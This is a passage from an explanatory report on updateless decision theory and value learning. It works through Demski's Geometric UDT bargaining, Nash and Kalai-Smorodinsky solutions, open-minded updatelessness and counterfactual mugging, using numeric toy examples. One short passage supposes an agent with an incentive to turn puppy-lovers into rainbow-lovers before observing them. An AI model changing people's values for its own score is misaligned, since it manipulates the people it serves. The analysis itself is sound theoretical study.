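So far, each extra rainbow has been worth as much as the first. Suppose instead that the value of a good in a world grows with the square root of the share of that world's resources spent on it, so a quarter of the resources yields half the full value. If rainbows get a share s, the world contributes

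50√s + 45√(1 − s).

This reaches its maximum of 67.3 when s is about 0.55. The agent uses this split of its resources in both worlds, for a total of about 134.5, compared with 100 for rainbows alone and 95 for the learning policy. Observation is still worthless, because the same split is best in both worlds. But the agent no longer neglects one hypothesis completely, and a small change in the prior now changes what it produces only slightly.

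The returns might also diminish across worlds, so that a person who knows there are plenty of rainbows in one world cares less about having more in the other. Let s now be the share of both worlds' combined resources that goes to rainbows, and suppose that the two worlds together are worth 200√s under the rainbow hypothesis and 180√(1 − s) under the puppy hypothesis. The best policies are again worth about 134.5, with s at about 0.55. But now only the combined share matters, so the agent can either split the resources the same way in both worlds or make only rainbows in the rainbow world and spend about 90% of the puppy world's resources on puppies.

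The plain learning policy, with s at exactly one half, is worth about 134.4, so the agent loses almost nothing by following it. If the agent cared slightly more about its own world, it would prefer to learn. The conflict in Demski's example is so stark partly because, under his hypotheses, extra units of a good never lose value.

### Following a good process

cousin_it doesn't expect people to be happy with an agent that makes rainbows for puppy-lovers. He thinks they would object because real people have a structure that the example leaves out. They do not regard their values as an unknown fact to which they assign odds. They want to follow a "good process", meaning one that they trust to tell them whether puppies or rainbows are right. If they built the agent correctly, it would not calculate with odds on values either, but would simply follow the process. If people really lacked this structure,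 he sees nothing wrong with the updateless answer.

He gives no formula, but we can express something close to the idea in the example's terms. Suppose a person cares about both worlds equally and wants the agent to make, in each world, the good the process would endorse there. Rainbows in the rainbow world score 100, puppies in the puppy world score 90, and everything else scores 0. The learning policy then scores 190, because she counts the successes in both worlds whichever one she is in. Making rainbows everywhere scores 100, making puppies everywhere scores 90, and making the wrong good in each world scores 0.

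This person's values give the other world as much weight as any fully nosy hypothesis does, yet she wants the agent to learn. Learning therefore fails in Demski's example because of a particular kind of concern for other worlds, one that takes no account of what the agent would have learned in them. In the proof, v_w(a) was the same wherever the agent took the action. For her, an action's value depends on what the process endorses in the world where the agent acts, so the proof does not apply.

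That seems a fair description of many ordinary attitudes. Someone choosing a present for a friend wants the friend to have whatever she turns out to like, in this world or any other. But not everyone would defer to the process in every case. In the 2018 discussion, Diffractor imagined looking at a mathematical universe whose inhabitants had decided that torture was good. Diffractor did not think it would be obviously irrational to hope that a cosmic ray would flip the sign of an agent's utility function there. Someone who hopes for this wants a certain outcome even where the process has led to a different one.

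A good process could also lead people to a nosy conclusion, like that of the person who thanks Zeus. Following the process would then commit them to a value that disregards what the process would have endorsed in other worlds. If the opposite conclusion would have been just as nosy, they again have two fully nosy hypotheses and a prior over them. cousin_it's diagnosis explains why the all-rainbow policy looks wrong to people who care about the process, but it doesn't help those who care about the outcome. Demski suspects that human values may well be nosy, so he looks for a way for the agent to learn even if they are.

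## Second view: let the hypotheses bargain

To keep the agent responsive to evidence, Demski treats the choice of a policy as a deal between the value hypotheses. The agent works out the policy that parties with those interests would agree on, and adopts it. No party would accept a deal that left it worse off than having no deal, so the agent can't sacrifice the puppy hypothesis just because rainbows are easier to make. Demski uses a rule from economics to choose among the remaining deals.

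### Nash's bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can cooperate to their mutual benefit in more than one way. In his example, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. They can swap goods but have no money. Bill's goods are worth 12 to Bill in total, and Jack's are worth 6 to Jack. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack everything but the box, and Jack gives Bill everything but the hat. Bill then has goods worth 24 to Bill, and Jack has goods worth 11 to Jack, so they gain 12 and 5. The product of these gains is 60, and no other swap gives a higher product.

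Multiplying the gains may look arbitrary, but Nash derived the rule from four requirements.

- No available deal is better for both parties than the solution.
- If the parties would settle on a certain deal, they still settle on it when some of the other deals become unavailable.
- If the range of possible gains is the same for both parties, they gain equally.
- The solution does not depend on the units in which each party's utility is measured.

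He also assumed that the parties can use lotteries over deals, and that there is some deal from which both gain.

The proof starts with the deal that has the highest product, using units in which both gains equal 1. No available deal has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of the first deal would have a product above 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line where the gains add up to 2. If every point in the square were available, the parties would have to settle on (1, 1), because it is the only point that gives them equal gains and that they cannot both improve on. By the requirement about unavailable deals, they also settle on (1, 1) when only the original deals are available.

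When we maximize the product, we don't need to compare Bill's units of utility with Jack's. If we multiply Jack's utilities by ten, every product becomes ten times as large, so the same swap still has the largest product. After the same rescaling, maximizing the sum of the utilities would leave Bill with at most the pen, which is worth less to him than what he owned at the start.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived another solution from different axioms. It gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained without leaving the other worse off. Demski says he uses Nash's solution mostly out of habit. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies compromises between agents that cannot communicate, compares the two solutions and offers a better reason to use Nash's. It concludes that Nash's may be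 a good Schelling point, meaning an option that separate parties would each expect the others to choose.

### Geometric Rationality

Demski's proposal takes its name from Scott Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality*, a series of essays that applies Nash's idea to groups of people and to conflicting desires within one person. One of these essays, *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, defines an agent with a probability distribution over several utility functions. To value a lottery, the agent takes the ordinary average of each utility function over the lottery's outcomes. It then combines these averages by a weighted geometric mean, raising each one to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. With two equally weighted utility functions, this is the square root of the product of the two averages, so it ranks lotteries in the same order as the product.

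An agent of this kind can prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to either outcome on its own. This violates the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern (the "VNM" of the title), which requires that adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options never reverse a preference between them.

The essay illustrates this with a married couple. The wife wants to live in Atlanta and the husband wants to live in Boston. His preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But he has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, and moving there would be far better for him than either city and about as good as Boston for her. They decide to move to California if the offer comes and to live in Atlanta otherwise, because he already does well in the 80% of cases where it comes.

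The essay gives no utilities, but it is easy to find some that fit. Suppose Atlanta is worth 2 to her and 1 to him, Boston 1 to her and 3 to him, and California 1 to her and 10 to him. The product of their utilities is 3 for Boston and 2 for Atlanta, so Boston wins. When the job offer is possible, planning on Atlanta as the second choice gives her an average of 1.2 and him 8.2, for a product of 9.84. Planning on Boston gives her 1 and him 8.6, for a product of 8.6, so Atlanta wins.

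If the offer then falls through, the couple still go to Atlanta and would not pay a penny to switch to Boston. They don't discard the California future after learning that it won't happen, so they behave updatelessly. The essay describes their wish for fairness as a preference that extends to other worlds, which this report calls a nosy preference.

### Demski's proposal

*Geometric UDT* starts by dividing the prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on. Write E(u | Hᵢ, π) for the expected utility of policy π if hypothesis Hᵢ is true. The agent also needs a fallback policy, π_b, which it would follow if the hypotheses reached no agreement. Demski uses the policy of an updateful agent. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximizes the product, over all hypotheses, of

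E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b).

Each factor is what a hypothesis gains over the fallback. Demski also gives a weighted version, which raises each factor to the power P(Hᵢ), the prior probability of the hypothesis.

Evidence affects the bargain through the fallback. An updateful agent that has seen conclusive evidence for puppies makes puppies, so the bargain must give the puppy hypothesis at least the score that this would bring. The agent is still updateless in form, since it chooses one complete policy and never revises the prior, but it measures every policy against what an updateful agent would have done.

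Demski mentions two kinds of updateful fallback. The agent could maximize expected utility under its updated weights, or it could use Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated weights and does what is best by that hypothesis. Both amount to the learning policy when the evidence is conclusive, but they can differ a great deal when it is weak. Suppose the agent in the rainbow and puppy example gets no evidence, so its weights stay at 0.5 each. An updateful maximizer makes rainbows in both worlds, which gives the rainbow hypothesis its highest possible score and leaves it with no reason to bargain. The puppy hypothesis gets nothing, as under plain UDT. With Thompson sampling, the agent makes puppies half the time, and the two hypotheses start from scores of 90 and 100. Demski says bargaining does not allow the agent to ignore any hypothesis completely, but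 with weak evidence this is true only if the fallback is Thompson sampling.

### No deal between fully nosy puppies and rainbows

In Demski's example, the agent can tell which world it is in, so the fallback is the learning policy. Both hypotheses are fully nosy, with rainbows worth 100 and puppies worth 90 in either world. He proposes bargaining as a response to this case but does not work out the result. The scores are as follows.

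| Policy | Puppy hypothesis | Rainbow hypothesis | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning policy (fallback) | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Make the wrong good in each world | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | −90 × 100 = −9,000 |
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 × −100 = −9,000 |

No policy improves on the fallback for both hypotheses. Mixed policies don't help, because the rainbow hypothesis loses 100 for every 90 the puppy hypothesis gains, wherever the agent changes its policy. This case therefore lies outside Nash's theorem, which assumes that both parties can gain. The agent keeps to its fallback and learns, even though always making rainbows has higher expected utility under its prior.

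However, the formula doesn't rank learning above every alternative. Making the wrong good in each world gives the same product, and so does making half of each good in both worlds. To be sure of learning, the agent needs a further rule, such as departing from the fallback only when some hypothesis gains. The tie also depends on the hypotheses being fully nosy. If each cares even slightly less about the other world than about its own, making the wrong goods leaves both hypotheses worse off than the fallback.

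### A case where both hypotheses gain

A deal becomes possible if puppies take relatively few resources to produce in the world where they are not valuable. For example, suppose the puppy world's resources can yield either 60 in puppies or 150 in rainbows, and the rainbow world's can yield either 90 in puppies or 100 in rainbows. The hypotheses are still fully nosy and equally likely.

| Policy | Puppy hypothesis | Rainbow hypothesis | Product of gains | Value by the agent's prior |
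|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning policy (fallback) | 60 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 250 | −9,000 | 125 |
| Always make puppies | 150 | 0 | −9,000 | 75 |
| Rainbows in the puppy world, puppies in the rainbow world | 90 | 150 | 30 × 50 = 1,500 | 120 |

Plain UDT makes only rainbows. Geometric UDT makes rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world, which raises the puppy hypothesis's score by 30 and the rainbow hypothesis's by 50.

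This is an example of comparative advantage. Producing one unit of puppy value means giving up 2.5 units of rainbow value in the puppy world (150/60) but only about 1.1 in the rainbow world (100/90). The learning policy produces each good in the world where it requires giving up more of the other, so both hypotheses do better if the agent swaps the locations. In Demski's example the trade-off is the same in both worlds, so no trade could benefit both hypotheses.

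Nash's proof shows that no mixed policy does better. If we divide the puppy hypothesis's gains by 30 and the rainbow hypothesis's by 50, the deal becomes the point (1, 1), the fallback is (0, 0), always making rainbows is (−2, 3) and always making puppies is (3, −2). The coordinates of the last three points each sum to less than 2, so no mixture of these policies, with or without the deal, can sum to more than 2. If both hypotheses gain, the product of their gains therefore can't exceed 1 in the new units. Demski's habit makes no difference here either. The puppy hypothesis could gain at most 50 without leaving the rainbow hypothesis below its fallback, and the rainbow hypothesis could gain at most about 83 under the same limit. The deal gives each of them 60% of its maximum, so it is also the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

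By the complete class theorem, a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes expected utility under some set of weights. Demski calls the agent's actual weights its honest prior, and the weights that would justify the bargained policy its fair prior. Dividing the gains by 30 and by 50 weights the hypotheses in the ratio 1/30 to 1/50, or 5 to 3, so the fair prior is 5/8 on puppies and 3/8 on rainbows. Under these weights, the deal is worth 112.5, always making either good is worth 93.75 and learning is worth 75. Any weight on puppies between 10/19 and 5/7 would select the same policy, but only 5/8 makes the two weighted gains equal, at 18.75 each.

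In the puppy world, the agent observes that puppies are what is valuable but makes only rainbows, just as it would have under plain UDT. In exchange, it would have made puppies in the rainbow world. If someone who loves puppies and lives in the puppy world has fully nosy values, she counts those puppies at their full value of 90 and prefers them to the 60 she could have had in her own world.

She does badly if the hypothesis overstates how nosy she is. Let k again be the nosiness of both hypotheses. The swap is worth 90k to the puppy hypothesis and 150k to the rainbow hypothesis. These exceed the fallback scores of 60 and 100 only if k is above 2/3, and below 2/3 no partial swap benefits both. An agent with the correct k would learn normally whenever k is below 2/3, whereas a plain UDT agent stops learning at k = 0.4. But an agent that wrongly treated a puppy-lover with k = 0 as fully nosy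 would leave her with nothing she cares about.

### Whether the bargain is rational

Demski calls the connection between his proposal and Geometric Rationality a bit weak because his proposal is VNM-rational and Geometric Rationality is not. But Nash's solution is not VNM-rational either, a feature Garrabrant accepts in his own theory. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) describes an arbitrator who must allocate one item between two people. Nash's solution prescribes a coin toss. An expected utility maximizer tosses a coin only if she is indifferent between the results, and then she would be equally willing to give the item to either person outright. Nash's solution rejects both of those options, so the paper concludes that it is not rational. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about both Nash's solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

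Both claims can be correct, because Demski's claim is about the policy and the two papers' claim is about the rule that selects it. Some weights make the coin toss maximize expected utility, but under those weights all the options tie, so the weights can't be the reason for choosing the toss.

The fair prior also depends on the available options. In Demski's original example, the learning policy is best only at a weight of 10/19 on puppies, where all four policies tie. In the case with gains, the fair prior is 5/8 on puppies. The evidence and the agent's honest prior are the same in both cases, and only the production costs differ. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer would use the same prior in both.

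How much this inconsistency matters depends on how often the agent chooses a policy. An agent using UDT1.1 chooses once, for every situation it will ever meet, so it makes no later choice that could be inconsistent with the first. The inconsistency would matter for an agent that bargained again whenever it discovered a new option.

### When two losses make a gain

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* noticed that the formula, taken literally, can select a policy that is worse than the fallback under every hypothesis. If a policy does worse than the fallback under two hypotheses, both gains are negative, so their product is positive.

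In both worked cases, if the agent is allowed to make nothing, the product of the gains favors doing so even though both hypotheses lose. In Demski's example, both hypotheses' scores fall to zero, so the gains are −90 and −100 and their product is 9,000, while no other policy has a product above 0. In the case with gains, making nothing gives −60 × −100 = 6,000, which beats the sensible deal's 1,500. The weighted formula avoids this result only because a negative number raised to the power 0.5 is not a real number, so the formula gives no score.

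The remedy is to consider only policies that leave no hypothesis below its fallback. Nash restricted his product in this way from the start, and Demski evidently intends the same, since he says that bargaining can only increase what each hypothesis expects to get. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth 1977) shows that a slightly stronger condition, that both parties end up above the fallback, can replace Pareto-optimality among Nash's axioms without changing the solution. The commenter also thought that the problem could easily be assumed away.

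### How to divide the prior

The result of the unweighted formula depends on what the agent's builder counts as one hypothesis. Suppose that, in the case with gains, she splits the rainbow hypothesis in two because she isn't sure whether people prefer to list the colors from red or from violet. Every action the agent could take scores the same under both halves. But the product now contains the rainbow gain twice, so the agent gives rainbows more importance. It spends 1/18 of the rainbow world's resources on rainbows instead of spending them all on puppies, and the scores move from (90, 150) to (85, 155.6). With ten copies of the rainbow hypothesis, they would be about (66.8, 175.8). The puppy score never falls below its fallback of 60, however many copies there are, but it can lose almost all of its gain because of a distinction that is irrelevant to what the agent should do.

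The weighted formula corrects this. Two copies of the rainbow hypothesis with a prior weight of 0.25 each contribute the rainbow gain to the power 0.25 twice, which is the same as contributing it once to the power 0.5. Anbarci and Sun trace weighted versions of Nash's solution to Harsanyi and Selten in 1972. Kalai (1977) proved in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* that they are exactly the solutions that result from replicating the parties in ordinary Nash bargaining. In the example, a prior weight of 0.8 on rainbows therefore has the same effect as four copies of the rainbow hypothesis bargaining with one copy of the puppy hypothesis, and both give scores of (75, 166.7).

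The same commenter doubted that exponents were the right way to include the weights, arguing that less probable hypotheses get more weight if the expected values are below 1. This seems right because raising 0.25 to the power 0.9 gives about 0.29, while raising it to the power 0.1 gives about 0.87, so the hypothesis with the smaller exponent contributes the larger factor.

Taking logarithms shows that the worry is mistaken. Write gᵢ for the gain of hypothesis i. Maximizing the weighted product is the same as maximizing

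Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) · log gᵢ.

Raising a gain by 1% adds about 0.01 × P(Hᵢ) to this sum, however large or small the gain is, so a more probable hypothesis always has more influence over the choice. If we measure a hypothesis's utility in units a hundred times as large, we subtract the same constant, P(Hᵢ) · log 100, from every policy's total, so their ranking doesn't change, even if all its gains then fall below 1. For example, if two hypotheses with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 divide a single unit of value, the sum is highest when they get 0.9 and 0.1.

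Demski claims only that the weights make the result less dependent on how one divides the prior. Some dependence remains when the parts of a hypothesis have different goals. *Respecting your Local Preferences*, another of Garrabrant's essays, gives an example. An agent may be in any of five types of world, where it can spend its time saving the world or playing video games. An hour of effort is i times as likely to succeed in a world of type i as in a world of type 1. The desire to save the world has a power of 2/3 and values success equally in all five types. The desire to play games has a power of 1/3.

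If the agent treats the desire to play as a single party that wants as many hours of play as possible across the worlds, the best bargain is to play all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and never in worlds 3, 4 and 5. But someone who wants to play a game usually wants to play it in the world he is in. The essay therefore splits this desire into five, one for each world, with a power of 1/15 each. The best bargain is now to play all the time in world 1, half the time in world 2, a third of the time in world 3, and so on down to a fifth in world 5. The desire to play has the same total power as before, but the agent can no longer make up for a lack of games in one world with more of them in another.

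The same choice determines whether Geometric UDT pays in counterfactual mugging. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the fallback is to refuse, and a policy of paying costs the tails hypothesis $100. The agent may not impose that loss, so it refuses, even though paying has an expected value of $4,950 under its prior. If the coin toss is part of a single hypothesis, the agent averages over heads and tails as plain UDT does, and pays. Changing the exponents would not make the agent pay in the first case, because the tails hypothesis would still lose $100 relative to the fallback.

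Demski divides the prior by what is valuable, which doesn't depend on a coin toss. Each value hypothesis therefore covers both heads worlds and tails worlds, and the agent pays. This seems the natural division for his purpose, but the formula doesn't require it. The builder chooses how to divide the prior, and that choice determines which losses the agent may impose for the sake of a larger expected gain.

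### Hypotheses that are exact opposites

*Geometric UDT* itself raises probably the most serious difficulty. Add two hypotheses to the case with gains, one that wants as many bells as possible and one that wants as few as possible. Whatever one gains, the other loses, so the only permitted policies leave both with a gain of zero. Swapping the locations of puppies and rainbows still brings gains of 30 and 50, but the product is now 30 × 50 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as for the fallback, so the agent is indifferent to the swap even though it would be an improvement that harms nobody. When a reader asked whether a single conflicting pair really makes the whole method fail, Demski replied that it does, unless he has made an error.

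Hypotheses that are nearly opposites cause a related problem. Each may be able to gain only a thousandth of a unit. Since only proportional changes matter to the product, doubling that gain to two thousandths is worth as much as doubling the gain in puppies from 30 to 60. The agent might sacrifice much of what the other hypotheses could gain for a benefit too small for anyone to notice.

Demski expects the rule can be improved. A simple repair for exact opposites would be to leave out of the product any hypothesis that can gain only if another loses, while still forbidding the agent to harm it. The bell hypotheses then drop out, the product for the swap is 1,500 again, and the agent makes the trade. The remaining hypotheses can always all gain at once, because the agent can mix the policies that benefit each of them. But this repair does not help with near opposites.

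Bargaining also doesn't help when the set of hypotheses is so broad that each one has an exact opposite. Demski thinks this will be common if machine learning generates the hypotheses. Suppose the set also includes a hypothesis under which puppies are as bad as they are good under the puppy hypothesis, and a similar opposite for the rainbow hypothesis. The swap that gives the puppy hypothesis 30 more gives its opposite 30 less, so the agent isn't allowed to make it. Any change that is better under one hypothesis is worse under its opposite, so every policy is Pareto-optimal and the agent has to stay with the fallback.

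For this situation, Demski suggests requiring the policy to be Pareto-optimal only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, designed so that it very probably includes the true one. A coalition of the puppy-lover and the rainbow-lover could agree to the swap over the objections of the two haters. He does not say how to choose the coalition, and the choice matters because a coalition of the two haters could just as easily agree to make nothing. The builder would need some other reason to think people are more likely to love puppies than to hate them. Hypotheses outside the coalition would still affect the fallback, through the updateful policy, but they could no longer veto anything else.

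## Third view: exclude such hypotheses or revise the prior

The agent's builder could leave nosy hypotheses out of the prior, or let the agent replace its prior when it discovers that the original was inadequate. Under bargaining, the agent instead keeps these hypotheses and looks for a policy that suits all of them.

### Whether nosy values make sense

Excluding such hypotheses would be easy to justify if nosy values were irrational, as cousin_it suspected in 2018. In his examples, the person who thanks Zeus condemns eating cows even where the cows have no feelings, while the person who consults HAL is only being cautious, because the computer may be wrong.

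The cautious person and the nosy person can behave the same way, but good enough evidence changes only the cautious person's mind. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that cows have feelings, eating them scores −10 if they do and 1 if they don't, and HAL is right 90% of the time. HAL reports that cows have no feelings. Eating them after this report adds 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = −0.05 to the value of a policy, so the cautious person still refuses. If HAL were right 95% of the time, eating them would add 0.475 × 1 − 0.025 × 10 = 0.225, and she would eat them. But if her vegetarian hypothesis were fully nosy, eating cows in the world where they feel nothing would add 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5 even if HAL were always right, so she would still refuse.

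If all apparently nosy values were caution of this kind, a builder could exclude them without losing anything. But Diffractor described the hope that a cosmic ray would reverse an agent's values in a universe that approves of torture. This hope is harder to explain as caution, because someone who holds it already knows what the inhabitants decided and isn't waiting for better evidence. The preference is also consistent, so calling it a mistake requires a moral argument, not one from decision theory.

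Diffractor did not think this hope clearly irrational, but still advised builders to leave utility functions with preferences over all worlds out of a value-learning prior. These positions are compatible because a person can reasonably hold a nosy value, but if an agent's prior includes that value as one candidate among many, it influences what the agent does even in worlds where it is false.

Demski's position shifted slightly. In the comments on *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, he said his argument would hold even if nosy hypotheses made no sense, because a broad prior contains many nonsensical hypotheses that are hard to rule out without learning. In *Geometric UDT*, he rejects excluding nosy hypotheses because human values may well be nosy.

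### What exclusion costs

Excluding a hypothesis means giving it a prior probability of zero. If the agent considers only the two fully nosy hypotheses about rainbows and puppies, excluding both leaves it with no prior. The builder then has to replace them, and the natural substitutes are versions that count only their own worlds. With these, the agent follows the learning policy.

If people's values really are fully nosy, those substitutes misdescribe them. The error loses little in Demski's example, since learning is worth 95 by the original prior and always making rainbows is worth 100. The loss is larger in the earlier case of swapping the places where the agent makes each good. People with fully nosy values would prefer the swap whichever good they valued, but an agent with the substitutes never makes it.

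It is also hard to decide what to exclude. A hypothesis that values puppy-like patterns in mathematics can be nosy, even if it looks harmless, because mathematics contains good models of other worlds. Excluding nosy utility functions doesn't remove dependence between worlds that comes from the agent's beliefs, such as a belief that Omega creates puppies according to what the agent would have made elsewhere. To remove that dependence, the builder would have to exclude worlds as well as values.

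An imaginary critic in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* objects that anyone who limits the links between worlds in a prior must explain why reality limits them too, or else the agent is deluded. Demski concedes for the sake of argument that reality doesn't rule out such links. He compares the restriction to assuming that an environment contains no deadly traps, an assumption that people who study learning often make without believing it. The comparison gives a good reason to use the restriction in a theorem, but not to build an agent that relies on it.

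### Making the agent's preferences local

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* suggested a "cheap fix". In the commenter's view, people's uncertainty about their own values plays no active part in the example. The agent will observe people, model them as valuing something and act on that model. The problem arises because its builders told it to promote the modeled values globally, which makes an updateless agent average over everything it might have found. The commenter thinks they should have told it to make its own outputs match the pattern it observes.

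Write v_w(a) for the value of action a by the standard that people hold in world w, and π(w) for what the agent makes there. One way to write the local preference is

U(w, π) = v_w(π(w)).

Every policy then has the same value as in Demski's first version of the example, where learning is best, so the fix works even when both hypotheses are known and fully nosy. People in the puppy world may want puppies in every world, but the agent considers only whether it has made puppies in that world.

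Like exclusion, the fix gives up the swap. Its other losses depend on what "locally" means. If the agent ignores only worlds where people have different values, it still averages over both outcomes of the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, so it pays Omega. If it ignores every world in which it makes a different observation, it refuses to pay after seeing tails, as an updateful agent does, and gives up a policy with an expected value of $4,950 under its prior.

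An agent that wants to match what it observes may also prefer some observations to others. A match scores 100 in the rainbow world but only 90 in the puppy world. If the agent could turn puppy-lovers into rainbow-lovers without penalty before observing them, it could raise the value of its policy from 95 to 100. The agent can't do this in Demski's example, because what people value there doesn't depend on the agent. Scoring every match equally would remove this incentive, but the agent would still not object to changing people.

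### An agent that revises its prior

A builder who excludes hypotheses or localizes preferences has to anticipate the problem. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider an agent that must correct its own prior because it starts out unaware of something important, such as a rule of the board game it is playing. The agent gives the missing possibility no weight because it has never thought of it, not because it has judged it impossible.

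When a new possibility occurs to an updateless agent, a closed-minded agent keeps its plan, while an open-minded one asks what prior it should have had at the outset, given everything it can now conceive of. The open-minded agent then follows the policy that is best by that prior among those consistent with what it has already done.

Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each either dares (keeps going) or swerves. One driver is a predictor that moves first but knows the other driver's policy perfectly. The other driver gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if both dare. A normal predictor best-responds to her policy. If she always dares, it swerves and she gets 0. If she swerves whenever it dares, it dares and she gets −1.

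She settles on daring, but the predictor also dares. She now considers for the first time that the predictor may be crazy, meaning it dares no matter what she does. Let p be the prior weight she thinks she should have given this possibility. A policy of daring is worth −10p, since she crashes only into crazy predictors. A policy of swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, because both kinds of predictor dare against it. She therefore swerves if p is above 1/10.

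| Revised weight on a crazy predictor | Value of daring | Value of swerving when the predictor dares | What the open-minded driver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1 | Dares |
| 0.2 | −2 | −1 | Swerves |
| 0.5 | −5 | −1 | Swerves |

Revising the prior differs from conditioning on evidence. The driver's original prior gave no weight to any world where the predictor dares against a policy of daring, so conditioning would leave her with nothing to rescale. She also does not condition the revised prior on what she has seen. If she holds to a policy of daring, the predictor approaching her must be crazy, because a normal one would have foreseen that she would dare. An updateful driver would swerve whatever p was, but an open-minded driver with p = 0.05 keeps going and crashes, because daring is the better policy by the prior she now thinks she should have had.

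Macé and colleagues do not say what p should be. Someone who treats all known types of predictor as equally likely would set it at 1/2, and someone else might estimate it from the processes that produce such opponents. Macé and colleagues also discuss reverse Bayesianism, a proposal to preserve the ratios between the old possibilities' probabilities when a new one is added. This doesn't determine the new possibility's weight, and critics point out that discovering a possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones.

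### Objections to revising

A reader of the essay complained that the driver loses value because she can take back a commitment. This is true in ordinary Chicken, where drivers commit to make the other side yield. If only one predictor in a thousand is crazy, a driver who always dares averages −0.01, while one who revises p to 1/2 and swerves gets −1. The essay's defenders replied that she is maximizing expected value by the prior she endorses, and with p = 1/2 she is right to prefer −1 to −5. The dispute is therefore about p, since the value of open-mindedness depends on how good the revised prior is. The driver has to revise hers while the other car is approaching.

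The reader also suggested that the driver should have allowed for unknown possibilities from the start. It would be sensible for her to give some weight to a catch-all hypothesis that she has overlooked something, and this might make her slower to commit. But it would not settle what she should do once she has thought of crazy predictors.

Another critic, who wrote the post that originally described races to commit, doubted that a reconstructed prior is well defined. To reconstruct it, the driver has to remove everything she has learned by observation while keeping everything she has worked out by thinking, and she may not be able to fully separate the two. She is thinking about crazy predictors only because one seems to be approaching, so it is unclear how likely she should have considered them otherwise. The defenders granted that nobody knows how to assign prior probabilities to logical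 facts, but considered this a problem for every theory that uses such priors. That is a fair reply, but an open-minded agent needs a way to assign them more urgently, because a closed-minded agent can keep using the prior it has, however poor.

The same critic objected that others can exploit an open-minded agent. If p is above 1/10, a normal predictor has a reason to dare. Daring makes the driver think of crazy predictors, so she swerves and gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by standing firm. Agents might then race to surprise one another rather than to commit.

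Macé and colleagues accept that this can happen. They define an unexploitable variant in which the agent keeps its old policy whenever revising it would let someone exploit the agent. But a driver using this variant also dares against crazy predictors. With p = 1/2, swerving leaves her 1 worse off against a normal predictor and 9 better off against a crazy one, so by her revised prior, the expected value of daring is 4 lower than that of swerving. Macé and colleagues therefore prefer the exploitable version. Its defenders added that opponents gain only by making her aware of things she would have wanted to know. That is less reassuring if an opponent can choose which possibilities to reveal.

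### When both hypotheses are already known

Open-mindedness does not help Demski's agent. The agent already knows both hypotheses, so observing the puppy world does not give it a new one, and the best policy is still to make rainbows everywhere.

Open-mindedness would make matters worse if the agent had overlooked the nosiness of its hypotheses. Suppose it began with versions of the hypotheses that count only what happens in their own worlds, observed the puppy world and started making puppies. It then realizes that people who value rainbows would also value them in the puppy world, and that people who value puppies would also value them in the rainbow world. Its revised prior contains two fully nosy hypotheses, so an open-minded agent switches to rainbows, whereas a closed-minded agent would have gone on making puppies.

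Adding a new value hypothesis needn't make the agent learn either. Suppose the agent thinks of a fully nosy hypothesis under which music is worth 100 in every world, and gives it a weight of 0.5. Reverse Bayesianism keeps the rainbow and puppy hypotheses at equal odds, so each gets 0.25. In any world, music now contributes 50, rainbows 25 and puppies 22.5, so the agent makes music everywhere and still ignores which world it is in.

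In a comment on *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, one of the original proposers says revision was also meant to cover "philosophy", meaning reflection on how to set priors. Such reflection could change the weights of known hypotheses. But if it raises the weight of the puppy hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.6, the agent switches from making only rainbows to making only puppies. The agent would learn only if the revision depended on which world it observes. Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values.

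### Paying for the same coin every week

Demski's 2024 essay extends open-mindedness in that direction. It begins with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega returns every week and always refers to the same coin toss. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks for $100 each time. If it had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid on tails. Under the prior, the policy of paying on tails still has an expected value of $4,950 per week, so a UDT agent never stops paying and has handed over $10,400 after two years.

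Demski expects people who were happy to pay once to feel foolish by the hundredth week. They may feel worse if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, since the digit could never have been different. Several readers had no such doubts about paying, and one pointed out that Omega might as well come once and ask for a recurring payment. Demski agreed that the case mainly persuades people who already share the intuition.

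The essay also includes a rough calculation in which an agent pays only some of the time. The agent has $500, Omega will come five times, and the agent maximizes the product of its final wealth on heads and its final wealth on tails.

| Payments | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
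| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Two payments are best, but this is a bargain only if the agent would have nothing in either world without a deal. If the agent could keep its $500 by refusing, every payment would leave the tails side worse off than no deal, so the two sides could not agree on any.

### Lizards who reward updating

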